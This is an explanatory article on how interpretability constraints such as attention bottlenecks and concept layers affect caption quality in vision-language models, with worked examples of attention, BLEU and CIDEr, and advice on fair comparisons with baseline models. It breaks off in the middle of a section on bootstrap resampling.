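# Interpretability constraints and caption quality in vision-language models

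## How a captioning model works and what constraints make it easier to interpret

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images, usually together with text, and produces text. One of its oldest uses is image captioning, in which the model writes a description of one or more images, for example for a blind reader or a search engine. Current captions are often good but sometimes wrong, and a wrong caption gives its reader little help in finding out why. A reader can't tell from the caption alone whether the model wrote "dog" because the photograph shows a dog or because the words already written, such as "a man throws a frisbee to his", made "dog" a likely next word whatever the image contains.

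Some researchers therefore build captioning models with a constraint, which restricts part of the process that turns an image into a sentence. The restriction can be in the architecture or in the way the model produces its words. It lets a person see how the model uses the image and, in some designs, change that by hand. Researchers compare the constrained model with a matched unconstrained one, called the baseline, to measure whether the constraint makes the captions worse or better.

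### From patches to words

Early neural captioners went from image to caption in very few steps. Show and Tell, an influential 2015 system, used a convolutional network to compress the whole image into one vector, and a recurrent language model wrote the caption from that vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this left the language model without any spatial structure. As a result, nobody could trace a word in the caption to a region of the image.

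Current models still use image regions. The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly do not publish their designs, but Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that releases the open Qwen models, has described Qwen3-VL in detail. The model follows the common design, in which a small network connects a vision encoder to a large language model.

A typical vision encoder cuts an image into small squares called patches. If the image is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14 pixels wide, the grid has 24 rows and 24 columns, or 576 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position in the grid. A stack of layers then mixes information among the 576 vectors, so the output vector for patch 300 also contains information from other patches. Many encoders add one more vector, the [CLS] token, which belongs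 to no patch and summarizes the whole image. An encoder in *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, an empirical study of captioners, turns each image into 50 vectors, 49 for patches and one for the [CLS] token.

The connecting network converts these vectors to the length that the language model expects. In Qwen3-VL it also merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbours into one, which would reduce 576 vectors to 144. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, feeds the patch vectors into the language model's input in the same way as word vectors. Qwen3-VL also uses a second route, called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the internal vectors of the language model's first three layers.

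The language model then writes the caption one word at a time (strictly one token, a word or a piece of a word). In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), slightly simplified, each step computes

p(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, Z) = softmax(W hₜ).

Here Z is the sequence of image and prompt vectors, o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the words already written, and hₜ is the last layer's output vector at the current position. The matrix W turns hₜ into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest scheme, the model takes the most probable word, appends it to its input and repeats until it produces an end marker. Every word after the first therefore depends on the image both directly and through the earlier words.

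### Attention, with one query and three patches

Information moves between positions, from patch to patch and from patch to word, by an operation called attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Each position that receives information has a query vector, and each position that can supply it has a key vector and a value vector. The model computes these by multiplying the position's current vector by learned matrices. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a key. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps these products from growing with the length of the vectors, because that growth would put nearly all the weight on a single position.

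Suppose the model is about to write a word, its query is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the image has only three patches. Then d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Patch | Key | Query × key | Divided by √d | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| Sky | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The softmax raises e to each of the three scores, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). The three weights are the attention map, which would show a bright dog and a dim sky if laid over the photograph as a heat map.

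Even here, the attention map shows only the weights, and what each region adds to the output also depends on its value vector. If the dog's value vector were (0.1, 0), the dog would still have a weight of 0.67 but would add only 0.07 to the output, less than the grass adds with a weight of 0.24.

### Why the maps of a full-size model are hard to read

The first captioners with attention computed one such weighted sum over the image for each word, which made them easy to visualise, according to *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*. Current models run many attention computations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own queries, keys, values and map. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL has 36 layers with 32 heads each. That makes 1,152 maps for every word of the caption, and the architecture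 does not show which of them matter.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested which attention heads carry image information into the text. They had ten models name the main object of a photograph in one word, an easier task than captioning, and blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. This revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in four cases out of five, apparently because the work is spread over many heads and others can make up for a missing one. The researchers then repeatedly blocked groups of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicts the score of the answer from which heads remain. It explained on average more than 77% of the variance in every model. The contribution it assigned to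 a head did not correlate significantly with how much attention weight that head placed on the image.

Attention maps were more reliable for patches. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a patch's attention weight and its measured contribution had a correlation of 0.70. Still, many patches with high weights did not matter, and some patches of plain background did, perhaps because the vision encoder had already moved information about the whole image into them.

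Skip connections also make attention maps harder to interpret. Each layer adds its result f(x) to the vector x at a position and passes on the sum, usually with some rescaling. This makes deep networks trainable, but it also lets information pass a layer without leaving any trace in that layer's attention maps. Suppose the caption so far is "a brown and white" and the next word is "dog". The model computes "dog" at the position of the last word written, "white". In layer 10, the position of "brown" may take up information from the image patch that shows the dog. Skip connections carry that information to layer 25, where the position of "white" takes it from "brown". The map in layer 25 then has a high weight on "brown" and none on the dog patch, although the information came from that patch.

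The image features that most affect a model's output do not always enter at the first language-model layer. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive image features at several depths. They recoloured one object in a photograph, gave the new version to some entry points and the old version to the others, and asked the model for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entries had the recoloured object, against 5% when only the first entry had it. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, the first entry changed 65 to 74% of the answers and the later entries changed none. The study tested questions rather than captions, but the results also matter for reading attention maps in captioning. A map from the first language-model layer of the original DeepStack model would look just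 as convincing even though that layer has access only to features that hardly affected the answer.

### Explaining a finished model or constraining it from the start

One approach, called post-hoc explanation, is to leave the model unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* does this with gradients, which measure how much a word's score responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. One of its methods, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral input, moves in small steps towards the real image and adds up the responses along the way. This gives each region of the image a score for each word of the caption. Caption quality is unaffected because the captions do not change. *Improving Explanations* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but notes that some post-hoc methods work through a substitute model and may misdescribe the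 original.

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case against relying on such explanations. Rudin argues that they cannot be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model's computation everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. She also shows heat maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such maps show which part of the image the network used, but not what it did with that part.

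She proposes instead to restrict the form of the model so that what a person reads is part of the actual computation. For images, she describes a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to classify the photograph, and those same similarities serve as the explanation.

A built-in constraint of this kind solves one problem but leaves two others. First, like a heat map, a built-in attention map doesn't show what information the model took from a region. A weight of 0.67 on the dog patch, for example, doesn't show whether the model used the dog's breed or only its colour. Second, the display is complete only if the constrained part is a bottleneck, meaning that all visual information must pass through it before affecting the caption. Otherwise, visual information can reach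 the caption without being displayed, for instance through a skip connection. This is called leakage. One test, called intervention, is to change the displayed quantity by hand and check whether the caption changes as it should.

### Where a constraint can sit

The designs differ mainly in which part of the path from image to caption they restrict. Some restrict attention by limiting how many image patches can receive weight, training the attention map towards regions that annotators have marked, or passing all the image information through a single attention map, as the TAB design does when describing differences between two images. The user can see which locations receive weight and can intervene by moving weight from one patch to another.

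Other captioning models put a readable layer between the vision encoder and the language model. This can be ordinary text or a list of concepts (named properties or objects), each with a score, such as "dog 0.93, grass 0.88, frisbee 0.04". It is far more informative than a heat map, and a user who sees that "frisbee" is wrong can delete it. But the language model doesn't receive details missing from the list, such as the way the dog leans into its turn, so it can only guess at them from the entries that are there.

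A third group of designs restricts the visual features themselves, passing on fewer vectors, coarser numbers or only a few active features at a time. Sparse CLIP, for example, is an image encoder trained so that most features are zero for any given image. Less information is easier to inspect, but these features have no names, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

### The dispute over the trade-off

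Many people in the field have assumed that a constraint must make the model worse. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which rule sets and decision trees are readable but only modestly accurate on hard tasks, while deep networks are more accurate but hard to read. The usual explanation is that a restricted model can represent fewer relations between input and output, so it performs worse if the best relation is not among them.

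In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalized the capacity argument for classification with two classes and found its limit. The argument is correct about the best available models. The interpretable models are a subset of all the models a training procedure may choose from, so the best interpretable model cannot have a lower error than the best model overall. But training on a finite number of examples does not find the best model. The trained model's error is the lowest available error plus some extra error due to limited data, and this extra error tends to be smaller when there are fewer models to choose from. Suppose that requiring interpretability raises the lowest available error from 5% to 7% but reduces the extra error from 6% to 3%. The total error then falls from 11% to 10%. With so much data that the extra error is negligible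 either way, the requirement would instead raise the total error from about 5% to about 7%.

Even when a good interpretable model exists, we may not be able to find it, because searching under a constraint can be computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a type of short logical formula that researchers believe no efficient procedure can learn, although a longer, less readable equivalent is easy to find.

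Rudin draws on practical experience to argue that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, though she does not deny that the trade-off can occur. She criticises a widely used graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The axes have no units and the curve is not based on data. She notes that anyone can produce such a curve by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. Captioning researchers risk the same mistake if they impose a constraint by cutting something out of a finished model. Rudin also reports that in a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data and so improve the predictions.

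Her positive argument relies on the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. If many such models exist, some are probably simple. Studies outside computer vision give this some support. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which the best opaque method beat the best transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. In *Sparse CLIP*, a study of vision-language models, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) also dispute that readable features must reduce accuracy, citing mostly image classification results.

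The Rashomon argument may apply only partly to captioning. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces the effect to noise, meaning that the same input can have different correct outputs. Predicting re-arrest is noisy in this sense, but recognising a chair is not, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin concedes that very complex networks dominate vision and language for this reason. Captioning combines the two cases, since whether a photograph contains a dog is settled, but ten people will describe the photograph in ten ways. This variation might allow an interpretable model to caption images as well as an opaque one does. It might equally affect only the choice of words, in which case the model would still need all its capacity to identify the dog correctly.

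## How caption quality is scored

To find out whether a constraint makes captions worse, researchers need to measure caption quality. Most use automatic scores, which compare a caption with human-written captions of the same image (the references), the image itself, or a list of the objects in it.

One example shows most of the differences between these scores. A model correctly describes a photograph as "a dog catches a frisbee". Two people wrote the reference captions "a puppy grabs a frisbee" and "a dog chases a toy".

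### Counting shared words: BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR

BLEU comes from machine translation. It works with n-grams, which are sequences of n words in a row. For each length from one to four words, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference. BLEU-4 combines the four precisions:

BLEU-4 = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the caption has at least as many words as the reference. If the caption is shorter, BP equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the caption and r is the number in the reference. Without this penalty, a model could get high precision by writing two safe words. BLEU also limits how often a repeated word can count, so "the the the" gets credit for one "the" if no reference has more.

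In the example, four of the caption's five words occur in a reference, as do two of its four word pairs ("a dog" and "a frisbee"). None of its three-word sequences do, so p₃ is 0, and the caption's BLEU-4 score is also 0 even though the caption is correct. Researchers usually reduce this effect by adding up the matches over the whole test set before computing the precisions.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the caption and a reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and counts every word in it equally, whether it is "frisbee" or "a". Here the series is "a … a frisbee" for one reference and "a dog … a" for the other. Each matches three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6.

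METEOR matches single words in the caption to words in the reference, and it also accepts words with the same stem or a similar meaning, so "dog" could match "puppy". It gives more weight to recall (how much of the reference the caption covers) than to precision, and it lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.

### CIDEr on one caption with two references

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a score specifically for captions. It measures how closely a caption resembles what most people write about the image, and it gives more weight to rare n-grams. The weight of n-gram k in a sentence s is

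gₖ(s) = (share of k among the n-grams of s) · log(|I| / dₖ),

where |I| is the number of images in the dataset and dₖ is the number of images with k in at least one reference. All the weights for one n-gram length form a vector gⁿ. CIDErₙ is the average cosine similarity between the caption c and its m references s₁ to sₘ, and CIDEr is the mean over the four lengths:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ gⁿ(c) · gⁿ(sⱼ) / (‖gⁿ(c)‖ ‖gⁿ(sⱼ)‖)

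CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) / 4

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images. The word "a" occurs in the references for all of them, "dog" in the references for 100, and each of the example's other words in the references for 10. With logarithms to base 10, "a" has weight 0, "dog" has weight 1 and the others have weight 2. (The base cancels in the cosine, and so does the first factor of gₖ here, because all three sentences have five words.) The caption's vector has entries 1, 2 and 2 for "dog", "catches" and "frisbee", so its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

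| Reference | Shared word with weight above 0 | Product of weights | Vector lengths | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a puppy grabs a frisbee | frisbee | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 3.46 | 0.385 |
| a dog chases a toy | dog | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 | 0.111 |

If "dog" had the same weight as the rarer words, both similarities would be 0.333. With the weighting, the match on "frisbee" counts more than three times as much as the match on "dog".

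CIDEr₁ is the average of the two similarities, 0.248. If "a dog" occurs in the references of 100 images and every other word pair occurs in the references of 10, the similarities for word pairs are 0.277 and 0.077, and CIDEr₂ is 0.177. No sequence of three or four words matches, so CIDEr is (0.248 + 0.177 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.106.

Most papers report a variant, CIDEr-D, which multiplies the result by 10, limits the credit for repeated n-grams and penalises any difference in length between caption and reference. Papers then usually multiply the value by 100. Neither the limit nor the penalty applies in the example, so a paper would report a CIDEr of about 106, out of a maximum of 1,000.

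### Comparing meaning, image and objects

SPICE converts the caption and the references into scene graphs, which are lists of objects, attributes and relations such as "dog – catches – frisbee", and measures how many entries they share. BERTScore gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence and pairs each caption word with the most similar word in the reference. "Puppy" counts as nearly the same as "dog", but "cat" may also come fairly close.

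CLIPScore doesn't need human reference captions, which *BEiTScore* (2026) points out are rarely available outside benchmarks. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with captions, to compute the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the caption's vector. But a single similarity score doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong, and *From Pixels to Prompts* warns that scores of this kind can reward a caption for mentioning an object that would fit the scene but isn't there.

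CHAIR looks for exactly such objects by comparing the objects named in a caption with those that annotators found in the image. It has two versions, and lower values are better for both:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = captions that name at least one absent object / all captions

If the caption were "a dog catches a frisbee beside a car" and the photograph contained no car, CHAIRᵢ would be 1/3.

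A model can improve its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects, so the benchmark AMBER also reports coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the caption names. *Cross-Layer Vision Smoothing* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed how trained models distribute their attention over the image. In LLaVA-7B, the share of named objects that weren't in the image fell from 7.1% to 4.2%, but coverage also fell, from 50.7% to 48.0%. Coverage doesn't always fall with CHAIR, since another method in the same comparison improved both in the larger LLaVA-13B.

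### Why scores from different datasets are not comparable

*TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the unconstrained design CLIP4IDC, trained on three datasets for change captioning, which means describing the differences between two images. With the same patch size, its CIDEr score was 328.7 on OpenImages-I, 144.7 on CLEVR-Change and 47.6 on Spot-the-Diff. For ordinary captions on MS COCO, *Interactions between visual encoder architectures and attention mechanisms in image captioning* (Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski, 2026) reports CIDEr scores between 84.5 and 117.6 for 28 small models.

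CLIP4IDC scores seven times as high on OpenImages-I as on Spot-the-Diff, but this doesn't mean its captions are seven times better, because the two datasets have different kinds of references. The OpenImages-I references come from templates such as "the … has disappeared" or "there is no change", so a model that has learned the templates and names the right object will match long word sequences almost automatically. The Spot-the-Diff references are free descriptions of surveillance images, which usually contain several changes, so two people may mention different ones.

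CIDEr's rarity weights come from each dataset's own references, so the same word can have a high weight in one dataset and a low weight in another. Adding references tends to raise BLEU scores because there are more n-grams to match, whereas CIDEr averages over the references.

A drop in caption score from an interpretability constraint is meaningful only if researchers scored the constrained and unconstrained models on the same test images, against the same references, and with the same version of the metric. Even then, a loss of 5 CIDEr points is proportionally smaller from a baseline of 330 than from a baseline of 50.

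### How two scores can rank the same models in opposite order

Suppose a dog has vanished between two images and the only reference caption is "the dog is no longer there". Model A wrongly writes "the cat is no longer there", while Model B correctly writes "the dog has disappeared".

Model A's caption shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five word pairs, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. Its BLEU-4 is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or 0.54. Model B's caption shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0.

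CIDEr reverses the order. This example assumes 1,000 image pairs, with "the" appearing in the references of all of them, each n-gram containing an animal's name in those of 10, and every other n-gram in those of 500. The template wording then has a weight of only 0.3, compared with 2 for n-grams containing the animal's name. The CIDEr score is 0.04 for model A and 0.36 for model B.

Such reversals occur in published results too. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that on OpenImages-I, a version with their attention bottleneck, trained without annotated regions, scored higher than the baseline on BLEU-4 (91.9 versus 87.5) but lower on CIDEr (324.4 versus 328.7).

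### Agreement with human judgement

According to *Rigel* (2026), earlier studies found that BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE often correlate only weakly with human judgement, especially when a correct caption uses different words from the references. The problem is worse for the long descriptions that current models write.

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song et al., 2025) collected 6,522 votes on image descriptions written by 14 models and by people. For each vote, an annotator saw an image with two descriptions and either chose the better one or called a tie. An earlier attempt to use ratings from 1 to 5 had produced inconsistent grades. *CapArena* then measured how often each automatic score agreed with the annotator, and how closely the resulting ranking of the models matched the human ranking.

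| Judge or score | Same verdict as the annotator | Rank correlation for models |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 0.683 | – |
| GPT-4o, shown a human reference | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| Preferring the longer text | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |

Guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give 0.333 in the middle column. In the right-hand column, 1 means the ranking matches the human ranking and −1 means it is the reverse. Choosing the longer text agreed with people more often than any of the traditional scores. METEOR came close, perhaps partly because it emphasises recall, which is easier to achieve with a longer text. CIDEr, the main score in much of the captioning literature, tended to rank the better models lower.

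CIDEr-D suits long captions badly, and its length penalty may be one reason. The penalty multiplies the similarity by e^(−Δ²/72), where Δ is the difference in length in words. This hardly matters for captions of about ten words, which usually differ little in length. But if a description is 20 words longer than a 120-word reference, the factor is about 0.004.

In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 ratings of long captions from 1,020 annotators, who scored descriptiveness (how much detail the caption covers), relevance (whether the content is right) and fluency separately. On two test sets, BLEU had rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.32 with descriptiveness, but only 0.02 and −0.10 with relevance. CIDEr's correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.07. A constraint that made long captions less accurate could therefore leave their BLEU and CIDEr scores unchanged.

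The two studies disagree about CLIPScore. Its correlations with Matsuda and colleagues' ratings were all positive, between 0.19 and 0.27. The studies used different captioning models and rating methods, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. In any case, the standard CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so CLIPScore cannot assess many long descriptions in full.

### Model judges and human reviewers

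A model judge is a vision-language model that sees the image and rates or compares captions. In *CapArena*, GPT-4o was the best judge, and its advantage was largest when the captions differed clearly. Without a reference, it agreed with human annotators in 74% of comparisons between models far apart in the ranking and 56% of those between closely ranked models. The annotators agreed with each other in 81% and 62% of these comparisons, respectively. An automated version of the test with 600 images costs about $4 per model.

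To measure how much an interpretability constraint lowers caption quality, a metric must distinguish between captions that may be very similar, because a constrained model and its baseline usually share most of their parts. Recent evidence suggests caution about automatic scores. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check 1,144 video summaries by six current models. The reviewers accepted 752 and corrected the rest, which were counted as rejected. The probability of scoring an accepted summary above a rejected one was 0.510 for BLEU-4, 0.528 for CIDEr and 0.558 for the model judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.5 for chance.

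The judge may be somewhat better than this suggests, because it counted errors in each model's entire output, while the reviewers assessed only the summary. The study also covers video, and the researchers did not measure how often two reviewers would agree.

Automatic scores can also favour a model related to the one that generated the reference captions. Reviewers ranked Qwen3.8-27B last of the six models, but BLEU-4 ranked it third, partly because some of the references came from a related Qwen model. *CapProbe* (2026) describes a similar circularity in model judging, where the references often themselves come from GPT-style models.

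Human reviewers can mark individual errors as well as give an overall verdict, but this takes longer. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) had art history students mark every mistake and omission in descriptions of artworks, which took 18 minutes per judgement, compared with 5 for an overall comparison. How closely reviewers read also affects what they find. In the video study, they recorded camera errors in 2.7% of captions when they read the summary and in 12.8% when they went through the same video section by section, partly because the section-by-section form had a separate field for the camera.

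Two newer methods try to locate errors automatically. PoSh, proposed by Ananthram and colleagues, turns a description and its reference into scene graphs and has a language model check whether each entry in one graph appears in the other text. Entries found only in the description count as mistakes, and those found only in the reference count as omissions. PoSh's correlation with the students' judgements was a modest 0.05 higher than that of the best openly available alternatives. The other method gives a language model only the caption and has it answer questions about the image. *CapProbe* uses this method instead of asking a model to grade the caption, because grades vary from run to run and answers can be checked against a known key.

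### Which score would detect which error

None of these studies compared a constrained model with its baseline, so the choice of score has to be based on which errors a constraint is likely to cause and what each score counts.

A model that attends to only a few patches, or receives only a short list of concepts, may miss small objects. Coverage measures these omissions directly if the annotators listed the objects, and PoSh counts them if the reference mentions the objects. CIDEr can also fall noticeably on short captions, since small objects often have rare names. CHAIR is little help because leaving out an object that the model would have named correctly doesn't change CHAIRₛ, and makes CHAIRᵢ worse only if the model also names absent objects.

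A language model that receives "dog" and "frisbee" without any information about who does what is likely to get the relation wrong. Word matching is poor at detecting this error. Under the assumptions of the worked example, "a frisbee catches a dog" gets the same CIDEr score as "a dog catches a frisbee", because the same words and the same two word pairs match. SPICE compares whole relations and can penalise the swap, provided that a reference states the relation in similar words. It is less reliable if the image shows several similar figures. In an example from Ananthram and colleagues, one description of a painting wrongly has the central man pouring water, but BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr, BERTScore and SPICE all scored it higher than the better description. PoSh or a set of questions about who does what would be a better choice for such images.

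A constraint can also remove details needed for a specific description. The language model may then generate incorrect details, which CHAIR detects if they are absent objects, but not if they are wrong colours or breeds. The model may also use generic wording such as "an animal plays outside". This contains no false statement, so the CHAIR score may even improve. For short captions, CIDEr is the most suitable common score for detecting generic wording, because it gives common words little weight and lowers the score when rare words in the references are missing. For long captions, human ratings of descriptiveness or questions about specific details are more reliable.

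## How to compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one

Comparing two models' caption scores shows how much a constraint affects caption quality only if the models differ in no other way. Suppose a new captioning model with a readable bottleneck gets a CIDEr of 113, and an ordinary model from an earlier paper gets 110. The higher score may come from the bottleneck, but it may also come from a better vision encoder, longer training, extra annotations or a lucky training run. The new model might have scored even higher without the bottleneck.

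### The same data, budget and decoding

Copying the baseline's score from an earlier paper avoids retraining but is risky. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a study of bird classification, retrained an earlier model on the dataset's official split because the original random split could leak test images into model selection. If the baseline can't be retrained, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends training the new model several times and reporting where the published score falls among the results. It advises caution even then, because one score doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

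The two models should have the same training budget, but their settings can differ. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained text models with most of their weights set to zero. Models with fewer nonzero weights needed larger learning rates, so they searched for a suitable rate in every experiment. A constrained model trained at the baseline's learning rate may score badly because of that rate rather than the constraint. The opposite error is to tune the constrained model for weeks and run the baseline once with default settings.

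Researchers also need to change one thing at a time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this for models that identify bird species from scores for concepts such as "curved beak". They replaced an encoder whose features depend on most of the image with one whose features each depend on a small patch. The accuracy of a separate classifier that named the species from the concept scores alone fell from 72% to 43%. Because the rest of the model template stayed the same, they could attribute the drop to the smaller field of view.

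Decoding settings also affect caption scores. Many captioning models use beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step and extends the most probable ones. Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski found that keeping two or three partial captions consistently gave better scores than keeping one, although it didn't change the ranking of their models. A constrained model that uses beam search would therefore have an unfair advantage over a baseline that doesn't.

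### Four models instead of two

Constrained models often receive extra supervision. Researchers may train an attention map on regions that annotators marked, and a concept layer usually needs concept labels. These annotations can improve the captions on their own, which can hide any loss in quality from the constraint. Separating the two effects requires four models. The CIDEr scores in this table are invented.

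| | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 110 | 118 |
| Constrained | 104 | 113 |

The constraint lowers the score by 6 points without annotations (110 − 104) and by 5 points with them (118 − 113). Comparing only the constrained model with annotations (113) to the ordinary baseline without them (110) would show a gain of 3 points, because the annotations add 8 points and the constraint removes 5. Someone who already has the annotations could train either model on them, so choosing the constrained model would lower their score by 5 points.

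The two drops in score differ by one point because the constraint and the annotations interact slightly, but interactions can be much larger. Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski trained every combination of seven vision encoders and four types of attention. Switching from simple soft attention to a more elaborate self-attention raised CIDEr by 24.9 points with one encoder (Regnet) and lowered it by 23.6 with another (InceptionV3). An attention constraint's effect on caption quality could depend on the encoder in the same way, so results from one encoder are weak evidence for a general claim. Part of these CIDEr changes may come from training, since the soft-attention models started with a frozen encoder and the self-attention models did not.

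*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) tests all four models on two tasks outside captioning. The tasks are naming a bird's species, with 112 attributes as concepts, and grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts. The bottleneck is a layer with one unit per concept. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Model | Error on birds | Error on X-rays (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
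| No bottleneck, no concept labels | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Bottleneck only | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Concept labels only | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck and concept labels | 19.9% | 0.418 |

On birds, the readable model (last row) makes 2.6 points more errors than the ordinary model (first row) and 3.7 points more than the model with the same labels but no bottleneck. Comparing it only with the ordinary model therefore understates how much the bottleneck increases error. On X-rays, the readable model appears to reduce error by 0.025, but the model with the labels and no bottleneck also reduces it by 0.018. The remaining 0.007 is within the variation between training runs.

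The second row also helps explain the increase in error on birds. A narrow layer alone raises the error by only 0.2 points, but its units have no names and nobody can interpret them. The error rises noticeably only when the units also have to match the annotators' concepts.

Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels to a model without a bottleneck by adding a second training loss. This loss trained the model's last layer to predict the concepts but still let the model use other information for its answer. They tried several weights for the loss. A captioning baseline could learn from region annotations similarly, through an extra loss on one of its many attention heads.

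Supervision can also come from another model. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained concept-based classifiers to imitate the outputs of an unconstrained classifier, which narrowed the accuracy gap with ordinary classifiers. The matching control would be an unconstrained model trained with the same imitation loss.

### Several training runs

Two runs of the same design give different models, because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this. In *Keyframes First, Motion Second* (2026), a study of video captioning, two runs with the same seed and input features had identical losses for seven training steps and then diverged. They diverged because some graphics-processor operations give slightly different results each time, and training amplifies the differences.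 With deterministic versions of these operations, two runs matched at all 93 steps compared.

Captioning papers have often reported a single run, so readers can't check whether that run was typical. *Diverse Image Captioning with Context-Object Split Latent Spaces* (2020) reports one of five training runs in its main tables "for consistency with previous work" and gives the averages in the supplement. The chosen run was typical, within one standard deviation of the mean.

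A small invented example shows how much the number of runs matters. A constrained model scores 3, 5 and 7 CIDEr points below its baseline in three pairs of training runs. The mean difference is −5 and the standard deviation is 2. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is

−5 ± 4.30 × 2/√3, or −9.97 to −0.03.

The factor 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution and is large because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. The data are compatible with a drop in score of anywhere from almost zero to 10 points. Five runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give a factor of 2.78 and an interval from −7.5 to −2.5.

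Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't show how much its scores would vary if it were trained again. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B with different seeds, in which the score for describing events in videos had a standard deviation of only 0.32 points out of 100. The weights were the same each time, and the model always chose the most probable word. The paper warns against using this small variation to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test items causes most of the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

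### Resampling the test images

Paired bootstrap resampling estimates how much a difference in scores depends on which images happened to be in the test set. The table shows invented CIDEr scores for a test set of four images, although a real test set would have thousands.

| Image | Baseline | Constrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| 2 | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| 3 | 120 | 113 | −7 |
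| 4 | 190 | 183 | −7 |
| Mean | 110 | 105 | −5 |

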